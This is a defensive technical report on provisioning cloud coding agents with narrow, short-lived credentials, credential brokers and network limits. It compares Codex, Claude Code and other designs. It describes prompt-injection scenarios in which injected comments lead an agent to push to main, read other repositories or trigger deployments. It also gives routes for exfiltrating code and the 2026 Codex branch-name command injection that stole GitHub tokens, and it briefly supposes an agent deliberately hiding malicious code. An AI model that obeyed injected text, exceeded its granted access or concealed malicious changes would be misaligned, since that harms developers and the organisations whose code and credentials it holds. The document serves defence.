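# Least-privilege provisioning for AI coding agents: credentials for one task, repository limits and clean environment images

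## What a coding agent is given before it starts work

A coding agent is a language model that edits code and runs commands in a loop until it completes a software task. Some coding agents run on the developer's own computer. A cloud coding agent runs on a machine operated by the vendor or the developer's employer, so the developer can write a task, leave, and come back later to a set of proposed changes. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Cursor's cloud agents all work this way. Before the model issues its first command, someone has to prepare its environment with a copy of the code, installed tools, network rules and credentials. Engineers call this preparation provisioning. Credentials are the tokens, keys and passwords that services accept as proof of permission.

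Provisioning matters more for a cloud agent than for an assistant in an editor, because nobody approves the agent's individual steps once it starts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete (L0) to agents that start tasks on their own (L5). At L3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session. At L4, the level of an unattended cloud agent, the person reviews only the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. That outcome is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague accepts or rejects. The paper's review of 142 studies also found that most proposed defences depend on a model's judgement. Provisioning avoids this dependence because its limits take effect before the model starts.

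### One run from start to finish

Take an invented task. A test is failing in one private repository; the project installs one private package, and the test reads a test database. The developer asks a cloud agent to fix it. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The developer submits the task, choosing a repository and a branch and describing the work. This step uses the developer's login with the vendor and a connection, usually made once, between the vendor and the code host.
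2. The vendor's system creates a sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands will run, or restores one from an earlier run. The task itself needs no credential yet, but a restored disk may hold credentials that an earlier run left behind.
3. The system clones the repository into the sandbox. The repository is private, so this needs a credential with read access.
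4. A setup script installs the dependencies. Public packages need no credential. The private package needs a token for the registry that hosts it.
5. The system applies the network rules for the rest of the run, and the setup phase gives way to the agent phase, in which the model issues the commands. No credential is necessary for the switch.
6. The agent reads the code, runs the test, edits, and runs the test again. Every test run opens the database, so the database credential has to work throughout this step.
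7. The agent, or a service acting for it, pushes the changes to a branch. This needs write access to the repository.
8. The system saves the environment or destroys it. Saving needs no new credential, but it preserves any that are still on the disk.

Products depart from this order in ways that affect credentials. Codex can reuse a prepared container for up to 12 hours, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The repository has then already been cloned and the setup script has already run, so the new run only checks out its own branch and, optionally, runs a maintenance script. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cached container, so the setup may have run for a colleague's task.

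The end of a run is also less definite than the list suggests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an ephemeral environment that runs on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. A Claude Code session, by contrast, stays open after the push, so the developer can send review comments or ask for further edits in the same conversation. The virtual machine pauses after a few minutes without activity, with its files saved, and the next message restores it. If Anthropic has reclaimed the machine by then, it builds a new one. Anyone who wants a credential to expire "when the task ends" must first decide whether the task ends at the push, the pause, the merge or the deletion of the session.

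### Least privilege, and why people got roles instead

All these credentials should follow the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder used that name in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for the rule that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Security engineers usually take the rule to include a time limit, so that extra rights for a particular action lapse once the action is over.

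Organisations rarely apply the rule to employees task by task. They assign permissions by job role, so an engineer gets whatever engineers might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise that organisations accepted because scoping a person's access to each task was infeasible. A developer's morning may consist of a chat message, a bug noticed in passing and a colleague's question, and no administrator could issue and withdraw separate permissions for each. Just-in-time access systems restrict access further by issuing credentials for a limited period after someone approves a request, but they do not determine from a task's content which permissions it needs.

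Many enterprises now provision agents as they do employees, with a fixed set of credentials for everything the role might involve. Noyan objects that this leaves each credential exposed during every task, including tasks that never use it. Unlike most human work, an agent's task arrives as text before the work begins, so software can read it and prepare a narrower set of credentials. Noyan even calls AI agents the first kind of user for whom access control by task is enforceable.

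Basing the grant on the task description seems right in principle, but Noyan concedes that an attacker who can influence the description may obtain an excessive grant. Descriptions also leave out resources the agent needs. For example, "Fix the failing test" doesn't mention the private package or the database, so whoever prepares the grant has to find both in the repository's files.

### Four dimensions of a grant

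A narrow grant can be narrow in several respects, and products tend to be strict about some of them and loose about others.

A credential's scope consists of the resources it reaches and the actions it permits on them. It might reach one repository or all of them, one database or the whole server. Cloning a repository needs only read access, while pushing needs write access. A token that can do both for one branch is still much weaker than a token that can delete the repository.

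A per-task credential is for one run and stops working when that run ends, while a standing credential stays valid between tasks. Access can also end before the run does. OpenAI, for example, makes a Codex user's stored secrets available to setup scripts and removes them before the agent phase starts.

Finally, the agent may be able to read the credential, or only to use it. Any command that Claude runs in a cloud session can read ordinary environment variables, apart from a few for telemetry. For keys that should stay hidden, Anthropic offers "network secrets", which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts, agent-generated code can likewise read environment variables, but the real values of vault credentials stay outside. A service that holds the real credential and adds it to approved requests is called a credential broker. An attacker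 who obtains a readable token can copy it and use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas an attacker exploiting a brokered credential has to act through the sandbox.

A secret's readability and its availability vary independently. A Codex setup secret is readable but available only briefly. An Anthropic network secret is unreadable but, until someone deletes it, applies to every session in its environment, whoever started the session. Calling either one "secure" tells a buyer very little unless it is clear which property is meant.

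### How access goes wrong

Prompt injection is the danger most specific to language models. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an issue, a code comment, a web page or an error message, and the model follows them as if the developer had written them. GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments from the issues and comments it passes to Copilot, and it withholds comments written by users without write access to the repository. These measures block easy attacks, but they don't cover a visible instruction in a file that the agent opens while working.

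Agents also make mistakes with no attacker involved. A coding agent can run a destructive command against the wrong database or write a password into a file and commit it. GitHub runs secret scanning on Copilot's code to guard against the second mistake. Least privilege limits the damage from such errors, as Saltzer and Schroeder intended, because the damage depends on what the credentials allow and hardly at all on why the error happened.

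Malicious code in a dependency can run without any action by the model. Package managers commonly run scripts that packages supply at installation, and those scripts can read whatever the installing process can read. In step 4 of the example run, this happens before the model has issued any commands, when registry tokens and internet access are often both available. GitHub checks the dependencies that Copilot newly introduces against its advisory database for known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but this check misses packages that nobody has reported yet. The model can add to the risk because models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, as Jha and colleagues note, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

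### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of an older problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output overwrite the billing information.

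The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when the compiler gained the extra permission. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own extra permission, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. Checking file names did not solve the problem, because users had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. The staff then added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and would have no capability for the billing file to give.

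A coding agent with a broad GitHub token is in much the same position as the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". Suppose someone comments on the failing test and asks the agent to copy a configuration file from a second repository. The commenter has no access to that repository, but the agent can open it with its token. If the agent's credential covered only the repository it was working on, the request would fail however persuasive the comment was. In this respect, a per-task credential resembles Hardy's capability.

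A credential broker prevents theft of a key by hiding it, but the key can still be misused. Anthropic's proxy attaches a network secret when the request's host matches one on the secret's list, even if an injected instruction caused the request. Preventing misuse also requires giving the key a narrow scope.

### Why the outgoing network needs its own limits

Even perfectly narrow credentials leave the private source code exposed, because the agent needs it in its sandbox to fix the test. The remaining task is to stop the code from leaving. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary entry for this is "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. Noyan cites a more recent formulation, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system. The example task involves private data by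 definition, and its dependencies and issue comments are untrusted content, so external communication is the part that an administrator can realistically cut.

Vendors set different defaults for internet access. When OpenAI introduced Codex in 2025, it disabled the agent's internet access once setup was complete. By June 2026, access was still off by default, but users could change it to limited or unrestricted. A new Claude Code environment starts with access to a limited list of sites that includes the common package registries. GitHub restricts Copilot's internet access with a firewall because, it says, the agent could leak sensitive information by accident or through malicious input.

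Network limits leave gaps that credential limits have to cover. In Claude Code's cloud environments, traffic to GitHub and to the hosts of network secrets bypasses the list of allowed domains. The agent needs somewhere to push its work, but an injected instruction could make it send data to a permitted host, for instance by writing the data to a repository that outsiders can read. Only the scope of the GitHub credential limits which repositories the agent can write to.

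### What the example task needs

The table sets the access that the task requires beside what a developer's own login would typically provide.

| | The task needs | An ordinary login typically gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | One private repository | Every repository the developer can open |
| Writing code | One new branch in that repository | Most branches in many repositories |
| Package registry | Download of one private package, during setup | Download of all the organisation's packages, sometimes publishing |
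| Database | Read-only queries on the test database | Reading and writing, sometimes on other databases too |
| Outgoing network | The code host, the registry and the database host | The whole internet |
| Duration | One run | Until expiry or revocation, often months |
| Readable by the agent | No, wherever a broker can supply the credential | Yes, in files and environment variables |

The right-hand column is an assumption about a common working setup, and setups vary by employer. For the entry on reading code, there is a documented example. Anthropic's `/web-setup` command takes the token from the developer's GitHub command-line tool and stores it for cloud sessions. Any session the developer starts can then access every repository the token can. The broker keeps the token out of the virtual machine, so code running there can't read it, but the access is still broad and long-lasting. Disconnecting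 GitHub deletes Anthropic's copy, but Anthropic notes that the token stays valid until the developer revokes it on GitHub.

The database requirement is probably the hardest to meet in full. A broker that adds keys to web requests helps little when a database has its own connection protocol, so the password may have to be stored in the sandbox, where the agent can read it. An administrator can still issue a read-only password that expires after a few hours, for a database that contains test data and is reachable only from the sandbox.

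## OpenAI Codex: secrets available only during setup, and the GitHub token flaw disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's Codex protects stored secrets mainly by removing them before the agent phase. In the example task, this works well for the package token but badly for the database password, because the tests need the password the whole time the agent is working.

This section first describes the rules OpenAI documented for Codex's original design. At the end of September 2026, the company announced a redesigned Codex Cloud, which handles credentials differently and was still rolling out to paying customers in early October. The older design is still worth studying because it is the one users complained about and security researchers broke into.

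### Two phases and two kinds of stored value

OpenAI, in *Agent approvals & security*, calls the arrangement a "two-phase runtime model". Without a cached container, a task goes through these steps:

1. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository at the branch or commit that the developer selected.
2. It decrypts the environment's secrets and runs the setup script, which has internet access so that it can download dependencies.
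3. It removes the secrets and applies the internet setting for the rest of the run. The agent has no internet access unless the developer has turned it on.
4. The model runs commands in a loop, editing code and checking the result. If the repository contains a file called `AGENTS.md`, the model uses it to find the project's test commands.
5. Codex shows its answer and the changed lines. The developer can open a pull request or ask for more work.

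A developer can store a value as an environment variable or as a secret. Environment variables last for the whole task, and the agent can read them. Secrets have an extra layer of encryption in storage, and only setup scripts receive them. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from Codex's research preview, an OpenAI employee explained that Codex passes secrets through a file that it deletes as soon as setup ends. Codex had previously kept each secret in an environment variable for the whole task, so the agent could read secrets too.

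Deleting the file does not delete copies that the setup script has made. OpenAI tells developers who want a variable to remain available in the agent phase to add it to the shell's startup file, and a script that does this with a secret exposes the secret to the agent. Developers can also easily expose a secret by accident. One user in the forum thread put a GitHub token into Git's global configuration so that the script could download private modules. Git saves that configuration in the home directory, so the token is still there when the agent starts unless the script deletes the setting.

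The offline default gives some protection against such leftovers. An offline agent that finds a token can't send it to a server, although it could still write it into the proposed changes. Willison records in *Codex agent internet access* that OpenAI warned of prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets when it first let users turn on internet access for the agent. By contrast, the sandboxes OpenAI hosts for its Agents API, which developers use to build their own agents, allow outbound access unless the developer restricts it.

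### What the cache keeps

Codex builds its cached container from the repository's default branch and keeps it for up to 12 hours. A task that resumes from the cache skips the setup script, so the optional maintenance script has to update any dependencies that have changed since. OpenAI says secrets are available only to setup scripts, so a team should test whether its maintenance script can download a private package before relying on it.

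Codex discards the cache automatically when someone changes the setup script, the maintenance script, an environment variable or a secret. This rule is sensible for replacing credentials, because entering a new package token also discards the cached container whose setup used the old one. Changes to the repository do not trigger this, so if they make the saved state unusable, the developer has to reset the cache by hand.

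The weaker part of the design is the cache, which colleagues on Business and Enterprise plans share. If a setup script leaves a token in a configuration file, the agent can find it hours later during a colleague's task, even if that task has nothing to do with the private package. In practice, a secret is therefore scoped to an environment rather than a single task. A separate environment for each repository, with its own narrow token, would bring that scope closer to one task.

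### The example task under these rules

The package token works well with the two phases. The developer stores it as a secret, the setup script downloads the private package, and the agent runs the tests with the package already on disk, so it needs neither the token nor the network. This is inconvenient only if the fix requires a newer version of the package. The agent can't download one, so the developer would have to change the setup and run the task again.

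The setup script needs its own token even when Codex already has access to the package. The user with the private modules had installed Codex's GitHub app on every repository in the organisation. Codex used the app's token to check out the main repository but did not pass it to the setup script, which therefore could not download a dependency from a second repository. Withholding the token frustrated the user, but it was the right choice from a least-privilege point of view because setup scripts often run code from third-party packages.

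Codex has no good way to store the database password. If the developer stores it as a secret, Codex removes it before the agent runs the first test. If the developer stores it as an environment variable, the tests can use it, but the agent can read it throughout the task. The developer would also have to allow access to the database host, and Codex sends all outbound traffic through a proxy for web requests, which an ordinary database connection may not be able to use.

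Some teams could avoid the problem by having the setup script load test data into a database inside the container. The password would then protect nothing of value, and the agent could stay offline. This works only if the data is small enough to copy and harmless enough for the agent to read.

### What users do instead

The same difficulty arises with any key that a program needs while it runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a Python program that calls several language models over the internet. The developer knew environment variables would work, but asked what secrets were for in that case. Copying the secrets into the environment from the setup script seemed to do the same thing with more effort, and the developer didn't want the complexity of running a separate key-management system.

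A user called Knavillus replied that the program has to read the key in an environment the agent can also read, and doubted that any scheme for separating the two would be worth the effort. Instead, Knavillus had Codex write the code and run the unit tests, which need no outside services. Codex also wrote the integration tests, which do need them, and Knavillus ran those locally once the pull request was ready. This keeps the keys out of the cloud entirely, but the agent can't check its work against the real service, and Knavillus regularly merged Codex's changes before reviewing them or running the integration tests. The method would probably fail for the example task, because the test that needs fixing depends on the database.

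The developer who started the thread was disappointed that Codex could not run the code it was writing, and considered creating keys only for Codex and discarding them afterwards. Each key would be a per-task credential made by hand. The agent could still read it, but a thief could use it only until the developer deleted it. For a database password that has to be in the container, this seems the most practical workaround, as long as nobody has to remember to delete the password.

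The user with the private modules mentioned vendoring, which means copying the dependencies' source code into the repository. This removes the need for a token, but someone has to keep the copies up to date. The user refused to write the token directly into the setup script because it would have appeared in the task logs.

That user also wanted to give Codex a signing key, because the organisation accepted only signed commits. In the meantime, the user downloaded each set of changes, signed it and pushed it again. This was tedious but safer, because a key installed during setup would have had to stay in the container while the agent worked, and the agent could then have signed anything in the user's name.

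These are two forum threads, at least one from the product's first months, so they show how the design hinders users but not how often.

### The redesigned Codex Cloud

The redesign gives the Python developer a better option. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a secondary guide that cites OpenAI's documentation, reports that Codex now offers network secrets too. The program receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved destination. Keys for language-model services would work with this method because those services use HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. OpenAI now similarly advises builders using its Agents API to keep third-party credentials outside the environment and to use a credential broker where possible.

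The database password is still a problem, because the proxy makes its substitution only in HTTPS requests on the standard port. The password for a database with its own protocol would presumably still have to be an environment variable.

The new design also changes how long files left over from setup can last. According to CodeReport Global, a developer prepares and publishes an environment, and each new task starts from its saved files. Publishing an update affects only new tasks, because existing tasks keep their own files. If a setup command left a token on disk, replacing the environment would not remove it from existing tasks. The guide recommends inspecting the prepared files and any shared credentials before giving colleagues access.

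Codex Cloud can now reach private networks, which the example task needs if the test database is not on the public internet. Tailscale, a company that sells private networking software, described the connection on 6 October 2026. The developer gives Codex a key that each task's virtual machine uses to join the company's network. OpenAI's instructions require the key to be both "reusable" and "ephemeral". "Ephemeral" refers to the machines, which Tailscale removes from the network after they go offline. The key is a standing credential that admits a new machine for every task.

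Tailscale warns that, by default, Codex could reach nearly everything on the customer's network. It advises customers to tag the key, so that the machines follow rules written for Codex instead of inheriting the access of whoever generated the key. It also advises giving agent keys an expiry date. For the example task, the rules should let Codex reach only the test database. The connection handles web requests and, through a proxy, other TCP traffic. Most databases use that kind of traffic, so a database client would have to support the proxy.

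Developers could also give Codex temporary credentials through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service rely on another to verify an identity, and access to private databases through Tailscale, according to IT之家's *OpenAI Codex 云端升级，可借助浏览器与桌面环境开发并测试应用*, a Chinese news report of 2 December 2026. Where a database accepts temporary credentials, a team could stop storing the password. The agent might still be able to read the temporary credential, but a stolen copy would soon stop working.

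### The branch name that ran as a command

BeyondTrust, an identity and access security company, found a flaw in Codex that did not depend on the agent's behaviour. It reported the flaw to OpenAI in December 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 30 March 2026, after OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI rated the flaw critical.

SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that when a developer started a task, Codex inserted the name of the selected branch into a shell command that prepared the container. Codex did not check the name for characters that the shell would treat as instructions. Anyone who could name a branch could therefore put commands in the name, and the container would run them while cloning the repository. This is called command injection. As in prompt injection, text that should have been data is treated as an instruction, but the shell executes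 it, so the attacker does not need to manipulate a model.

The container had a readable GitHub token at that moment because it needed one to clone the repository. The injected commands could copy the token into the task's output or send it over the network, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

An attacker had to be able to create the branch in a repository, and a victim had to run Codex on it. In a shared repository, one malicious branch could affect several colleagues. The researchers also found a way to disguise the branch's name so that it looked ordinary in Codex's interface, and a developer who checked the branch before starting the task might not have noticed anything wrong.

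### Which credentials the flaw exposed

Ordinary tasks exposed the user's OAuth token, which Codex uses to act on GitHub on the user's behalf. SC Media reports that these tokens were short-lived but had high permissions by default, and that an attacker who stole one could access the victim's GitHub account. In companies that had given Codex broad permissions, the attacker could then move on to other repositories and workflows.

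Code reviews exposed a different credential, an installation access token. If someone mentioned Codex in a comment or pull request on the malicious branch, Codex created a container for the review, and the researchers extracted the token from it. The token belongs to the app rather than a person, and its access depends on the repositories and permissions the organisation gave the app. For example, the forum user's organisation had given Codex's app access to all its repositories, and the OpenAI employee in the same thread told users that the app needed permission to read and write code and pull requests.

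Press accounts differ on how the flaw affected the versions of Codex that run on a developer's computer. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* describes the command-line tool and editor integrations as flawed in the same way. SiliconANGLE reports more specifically that an attacker could use login credentials stored on the computer to reproduce the attack through Codex's back-end services. If that is accurate, the attacker would first have had to obtain those credentials, which is much harder than naming a branch.

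### What OpenAI fixed and what the flaw shows about the design

OpenAI made its first fixes within a week of the report and finished repairing its handling of branch names in January 2026. It closed the hole BeyondTrust had found by improving its input checks and its escaping of special characters, which stops a shell from treating them as instructions. OpenAI also reduced the exposure of tokens inside containers and limited their scope and lifetime during a task, which should reduce the damage from a similar mistake. Neither SC Media nor SiliconANGLE gives the new limits, so a customer can't tell from their coverage how many repositories a stolen token would now open.

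Removing secrets before the agent phase could not have prevented this theft, because the injected commands ran during setup. The stolen GitHub token was also one that Codex needed to fetch the code, not a secret the developer had stored. The offline default did not help either, because the setup phase has internet access. Restricting setup to the code host and the package registries would have made it harder to send the token out, but the commands could still have written it into the task's output. The setup phase should have at least as much protection as the agent phase, because it has more credentials and a more open network, and it runs third-party code.

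The tokens' short life offered limited protection. A token found in an old log would have expired, but the injected commands ran while the token was valid, and a script can copy private repositories in minutes. The thief would keep those copies after the token expired. If the token also allowed writing, the thief could create malicious branches in other repositories and wait for someone to use them.

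Limiting the token to one repository would have made the biggest difference, because the flaw was so serious due to the access it gave to the victim's other repositories. The attacker could already create a branch in the one repository, so a token for it alone would have revealed little that they couldn't already read. The token might still have been useful if the victim had extra rights, such as permission to merge changes.

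BeyondTrust advised customers to audit the permissions of their coding agents, watch shared repositories for unusual branch names and rotate GitHub tokens regularly. The audit seems the most valuable of these measures, because regular rotation does little against the theft of a short-lived token, and monitoring branch names addresses only one route into the container. An organisation can begin the audit with the list of repositories on which it has installed Codex's GitHub app, removing the app from those where nobody uses Codex.

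## Claude Code on the web: credentials kept outside the sandbox

The attack on Codex worked because the container held a readable GitHub token while it cloned the repository. In Claude Code on the web, whose runs Anthropic now calls cloud sessions, the GitHub token never enters the virtual machine. An Anthropic proxy adds it to requests on their way to GitHub, so an attacker inside the sandbox can't copy it. The attacker can still send requests through the proxy, which now checks fewer things about each push than it did at the product's launch in 2025.

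### One git push through the proxy

Suppose Claude has fixed the failing test and is about to push. Under the design in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the push goes through these steps:

1. The git client in the sandbox contacts the proxy and presents a credential that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works only at the proxy and means nothing to GitHub.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
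3. The proxy inspects the push itself, for example to make sure that it goes only to the branch configured for the session.
4. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub applies the token's permissions and any rules of its own, then updates the branch.

Step 3 requires a proxy that can parse git's push requests. When git pushes over HTTPS, the repository's name is in the URL, but the branch's name is in the request body, which includes a list of the branches and tags to update. Each entry gives the old and new commit, with zeros in place of the new commit for a deletion. A proxy that reads this list can refuse a particular branch, a tag or a deletion. A proxy that reads only the URL can't distinguish a push to a new branch from a push to `main`.

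Anthropic has since dropped the branch check. According to the July 2026 version of its *Configure cloud environments*, a push worked only on the session's current branch. In the November version, Anthropic says the proxy rejects deletions and tags but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic gives no reason for the change and refers customers to GitHub's branch protection rules. An injected instruction could therefore make Claude push straight to `main` if the developer's token permits it and no rule blocks it. GitHub, by contrast, restricts its own agent to one branch.

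### What an attacker in the sandbox can reach

An attacker who controlled everything in the sandbox, through prompt injection or a malicious package, could not reach the real GitHub token. The attacker could read the source code, the ordinary environment variables and presumably the proxy credential, which is of little use elsewhere.

The attacker can also make GitHub requests as the developer. The proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it refuses to download source archives of any others, even public ones. The current documentation doesn't state this limit for git cloning and fetching, although Anthropic's 2025 article described a proxy that validated repository destinations. The proxy also rejects all GitHub GraphQL requests. These would be harder to check by repository because they all go to the same address, with the details in the body.

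If a developer turns on Auto-fix, Claude watches a pull request and may reply to reviewers from the developer's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger automation like Atlantis, a tool that changes cloud infrastructure in response to commands in pull request comments. An attacker who can get Claude to post the right comment might deploy something without seeing a credential. Anthropic suggests leaving Auto-fix off in repositories where comments can trigger such automation.

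The source code can leave by other routes. The default list of allowed sites includes every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so an attacker could upload the code to their own account. An administrator can clear the "Allow package managers" box and list only the hosts a project needs. Even with network access disabled, Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

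A developer can also undo the protection by accident. When the environment settings contain no token, programs that look for one find the placeholder `proxy-injected`. If the developer adds a real token to those settings, it passes into the sandbox unchanged, and any command there can read it.

### How broad the stored token is

The proxy can only narrow what the stored GitHub token already allows, so the way a developer connects GitHub matters. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, both connection methods gave a session access to every repository visible to the developer's account. Anthropic wrote then that installing its GitHub app was "not a session-level access control".

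By late November, Anthropic had changed this for developers who connect through the browser. Their sessions can clone any public repository but can work in a private one only if the app's installation covers it. An organisation can therefore choose which private repositories to open to Claude. The limit doesn't apply to tokens stored with the `/web-setup` command, which work whether or not the organisation has installed the app. That is a good reason to leave "Quick setup" off on Team and Enterprise plans, where the command is unavailable until an owner turns that setting on.

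The command also warns developers whose token lacks GitHub's `workflow` permission, because GitHub can reject pushes that change automation files. For the example task, the developer should ignore the warning, because a changed automation file can run on GitHub's machines as soon as someone pushes it, often with access to secrets stored in the repository's settings. An attacker who could edit such a file might obtain credentials that were never in the sandbox.

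With either method, the stored token is a standing credential, even though the proxy limits what each session can do with it.

### How a credential broker works

Anthropic's git proxy is a credential broker for one service. Brokers for other services follow the same pattern, with a few extra parts.

Many programs won't start without a key, so the sandbox holds a placeholder, as in the redesigned Codex Cloud. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the same setup for Docker sandboxes, which run coding agents on the developer's computer. The agent is given a value such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the computer replaces it with the real key.

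An ordinary proxy passes HTTPS traffic along without being able to read or change it, as Anthropic explains in its advice on deploying agents securely. To add a credential, a broker has to end the encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the real service. It presents its own certificate in place of the service's, and programs in the sandbox accept that certificate only if they trust the certificate authority that issued it. An administrator therefore has to install the broker's authority in the sandbox beforehand.

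Anyone who steals a certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to every sandbox that trusts that authority. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a design that gives each sandbox its own short-lived authority and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. A stolen key would work against only one sandbox.

The broker also needs a rule for which requests receive the credential, usually based on the destination host. Docker's rule for GitHub lists six hosts, including `github.com` and `api.github.com`, and Anthropic also matches its network secrets by host. This prevents the broker from sending the key to an attacker's server, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does on an approved host.

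Anthropic and Docker store the real secret in different places. Anthropic stores GitHub credentials in encrypted form on its own servers. Docker uses the operating system's keychain, or stores only a reference to a password manager and fetches the value when needed. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker falls back to a file protected only by file permissions. Companies that run Claude Code sessions on their own infrastructure must supply their own git credentials, but can opt in to Anthropic's git proxy.

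### Three other designs

Docker's defaults protect a secret well from being read but give it a wide scope. A stored secret is available to all sandboxes unless the developer limits it to one. For GitHub, Docker suggests using the token from the developer's command-line tool, the same broad token that `/web-setup` sends to Anthropic. A developer who followed the instructions for the example task would therefore let every new sandbox act on GitHub with their full login.

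Docker can also forward the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs data with private keys without revealing them. This would have helped the Codex user who needed signed commits, because the key would have stayed on the user's computer. The coding agent could still have signed something it shouldn't, since any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

OpenAI's Agents API lets developers connect their own sandboxes. Under OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026), the application's main OpenAI key stays outside the sandbox, which receives a separate key. Agent-generated code can read this second key, but the key can only connect an environment to OpenAI. E2B, which hosts sandboxes, tells its customers that this is the only credential that enters the agent's sandbox. OpenAI recommends a broker for services such as GitHub, which the developer has to configure.

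OpenAI's environment key and Anthropic's git credential both let a sandbox identify itself. Each is readable inside the sandbox but designed to be of little use to a thief. The guidance is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's proxy because a developer can forget to follow it.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, an open-source research environment with a local git "gateway". Before the agent starts, Terok copies the project into a separate gateway repository for that task. The agent can commit, branch and push freely, but its pushes go only to the gateway. A person then inspects the result and decides what to forward to the real repository on GitHub.

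In the example task, a mistaken push to `main` would change only the gateway's copy. Holding the changes locally also prevents automation on GitHub from running them before anyone has looked at them. A pull request doesn't offer this protection, because the agent's branch is already on GitHub when the reviewer opens the pull request.

The person forwarding the changes has to spot any problems in them. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this is a burden, especially if an agent deliberately hides malicious code, but argue that checking one finished result takes less effort than approving every command. That seems right, but a tired reviewer could approve a large change without checking it carefully. The paper reports no trials of attacks against the software, so the case for the gateway rests on its design.

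### Using a credential without reading it

An attacker can still misuse a hidden key, and the possible damage depends on what the broker checks. Suppose someone hides instructions in a comment on the failing test. The table assumes that the developer's token can write to every repository involved, that GitHub has no branch rules, and that only one repository is attached to the session.

| The agent tries to | Broker checks only the host | Anthropic's proxy, November 2026 | Broker checks repository, branch and operation |
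|---|---|---|---|
| Push the fix to the task's new branch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push to `main` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete a branch with `git push` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read a second private repository through the API | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Post a comment that starts a deployment | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Push malicious code to the task's new branch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

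A broker that checks only the host prevents theft of the token, so the attacker loses access when the sandbox closes. During the run, though, the attacker can still take every action on GitHub that the token allows. The stricter broker blocks most of the dangerous actions while allowing the fix. It doesn't check whether the code is good, so the last row still depends on a reviewer.

Some products already support stricter rules. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, a tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox, a proxy lets Claude read from GitHub's API but blocks write requests. When Claude tries to create a file, the proxy blocks the request and logs its method, its path and the reason for the block. The user then writes a policy that grants access to one repository. In an example from Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, a broker supplies a Stripe key but blocks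 refunds and payouts.

Someone has to write these rules for each service, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, a rule that blocks `POST` requests would stop an agent from creating a pull request through GitHub's API, but it would also stop git from fetching code, because git uses `POST` for both fetches and pushes. Limiting the token to one repository is simpler and works even if the broker fails to block a request it should. The broker's rules are most useful for limits that the service can't put on a token.

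Whether the agent can read the secret depends on where the broker inserts it. In August 2026, Docker's experimental "custom secrets" replaced a placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request to an approved host, including the body. If that host stores and returns text, an agent could in principle save a note containing the placeholder and read back the key. Inserting credentials only into authentication headers avoids most of this risk.

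### Where brokers don't work well

The token for the private package in the example task is hard to supply through Anthropic's broker. Setup scripts can't use network secrets, because Claude Code connects to the broker only after setup has finished. The broker also never adds these secrets to requests for the main public registries, including npm and PyPI. If the company keeps its private package on npm, it has to put the token somewhere readable, such as the setup script or an environment variable. Codex handles this token better, by removing it before the agent starts. A company with its own registry could use a network secret if the registry accepts connections from the internet and Claude installs the package during the session.

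Database access is no easier to provide than it was in Codex, because these brokers handle only web requests. Anthropic's advice for building secure agents describes a workaround in which the agent calls a tool and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated connection. Claude could look up a record this way, but the failing test opens its own database connection and doesn't use the tool. A team would have to rewrite the test or, as with Codex, load harmless data into a local database. Each Claude session includes PostgreSQL, which can host that database.

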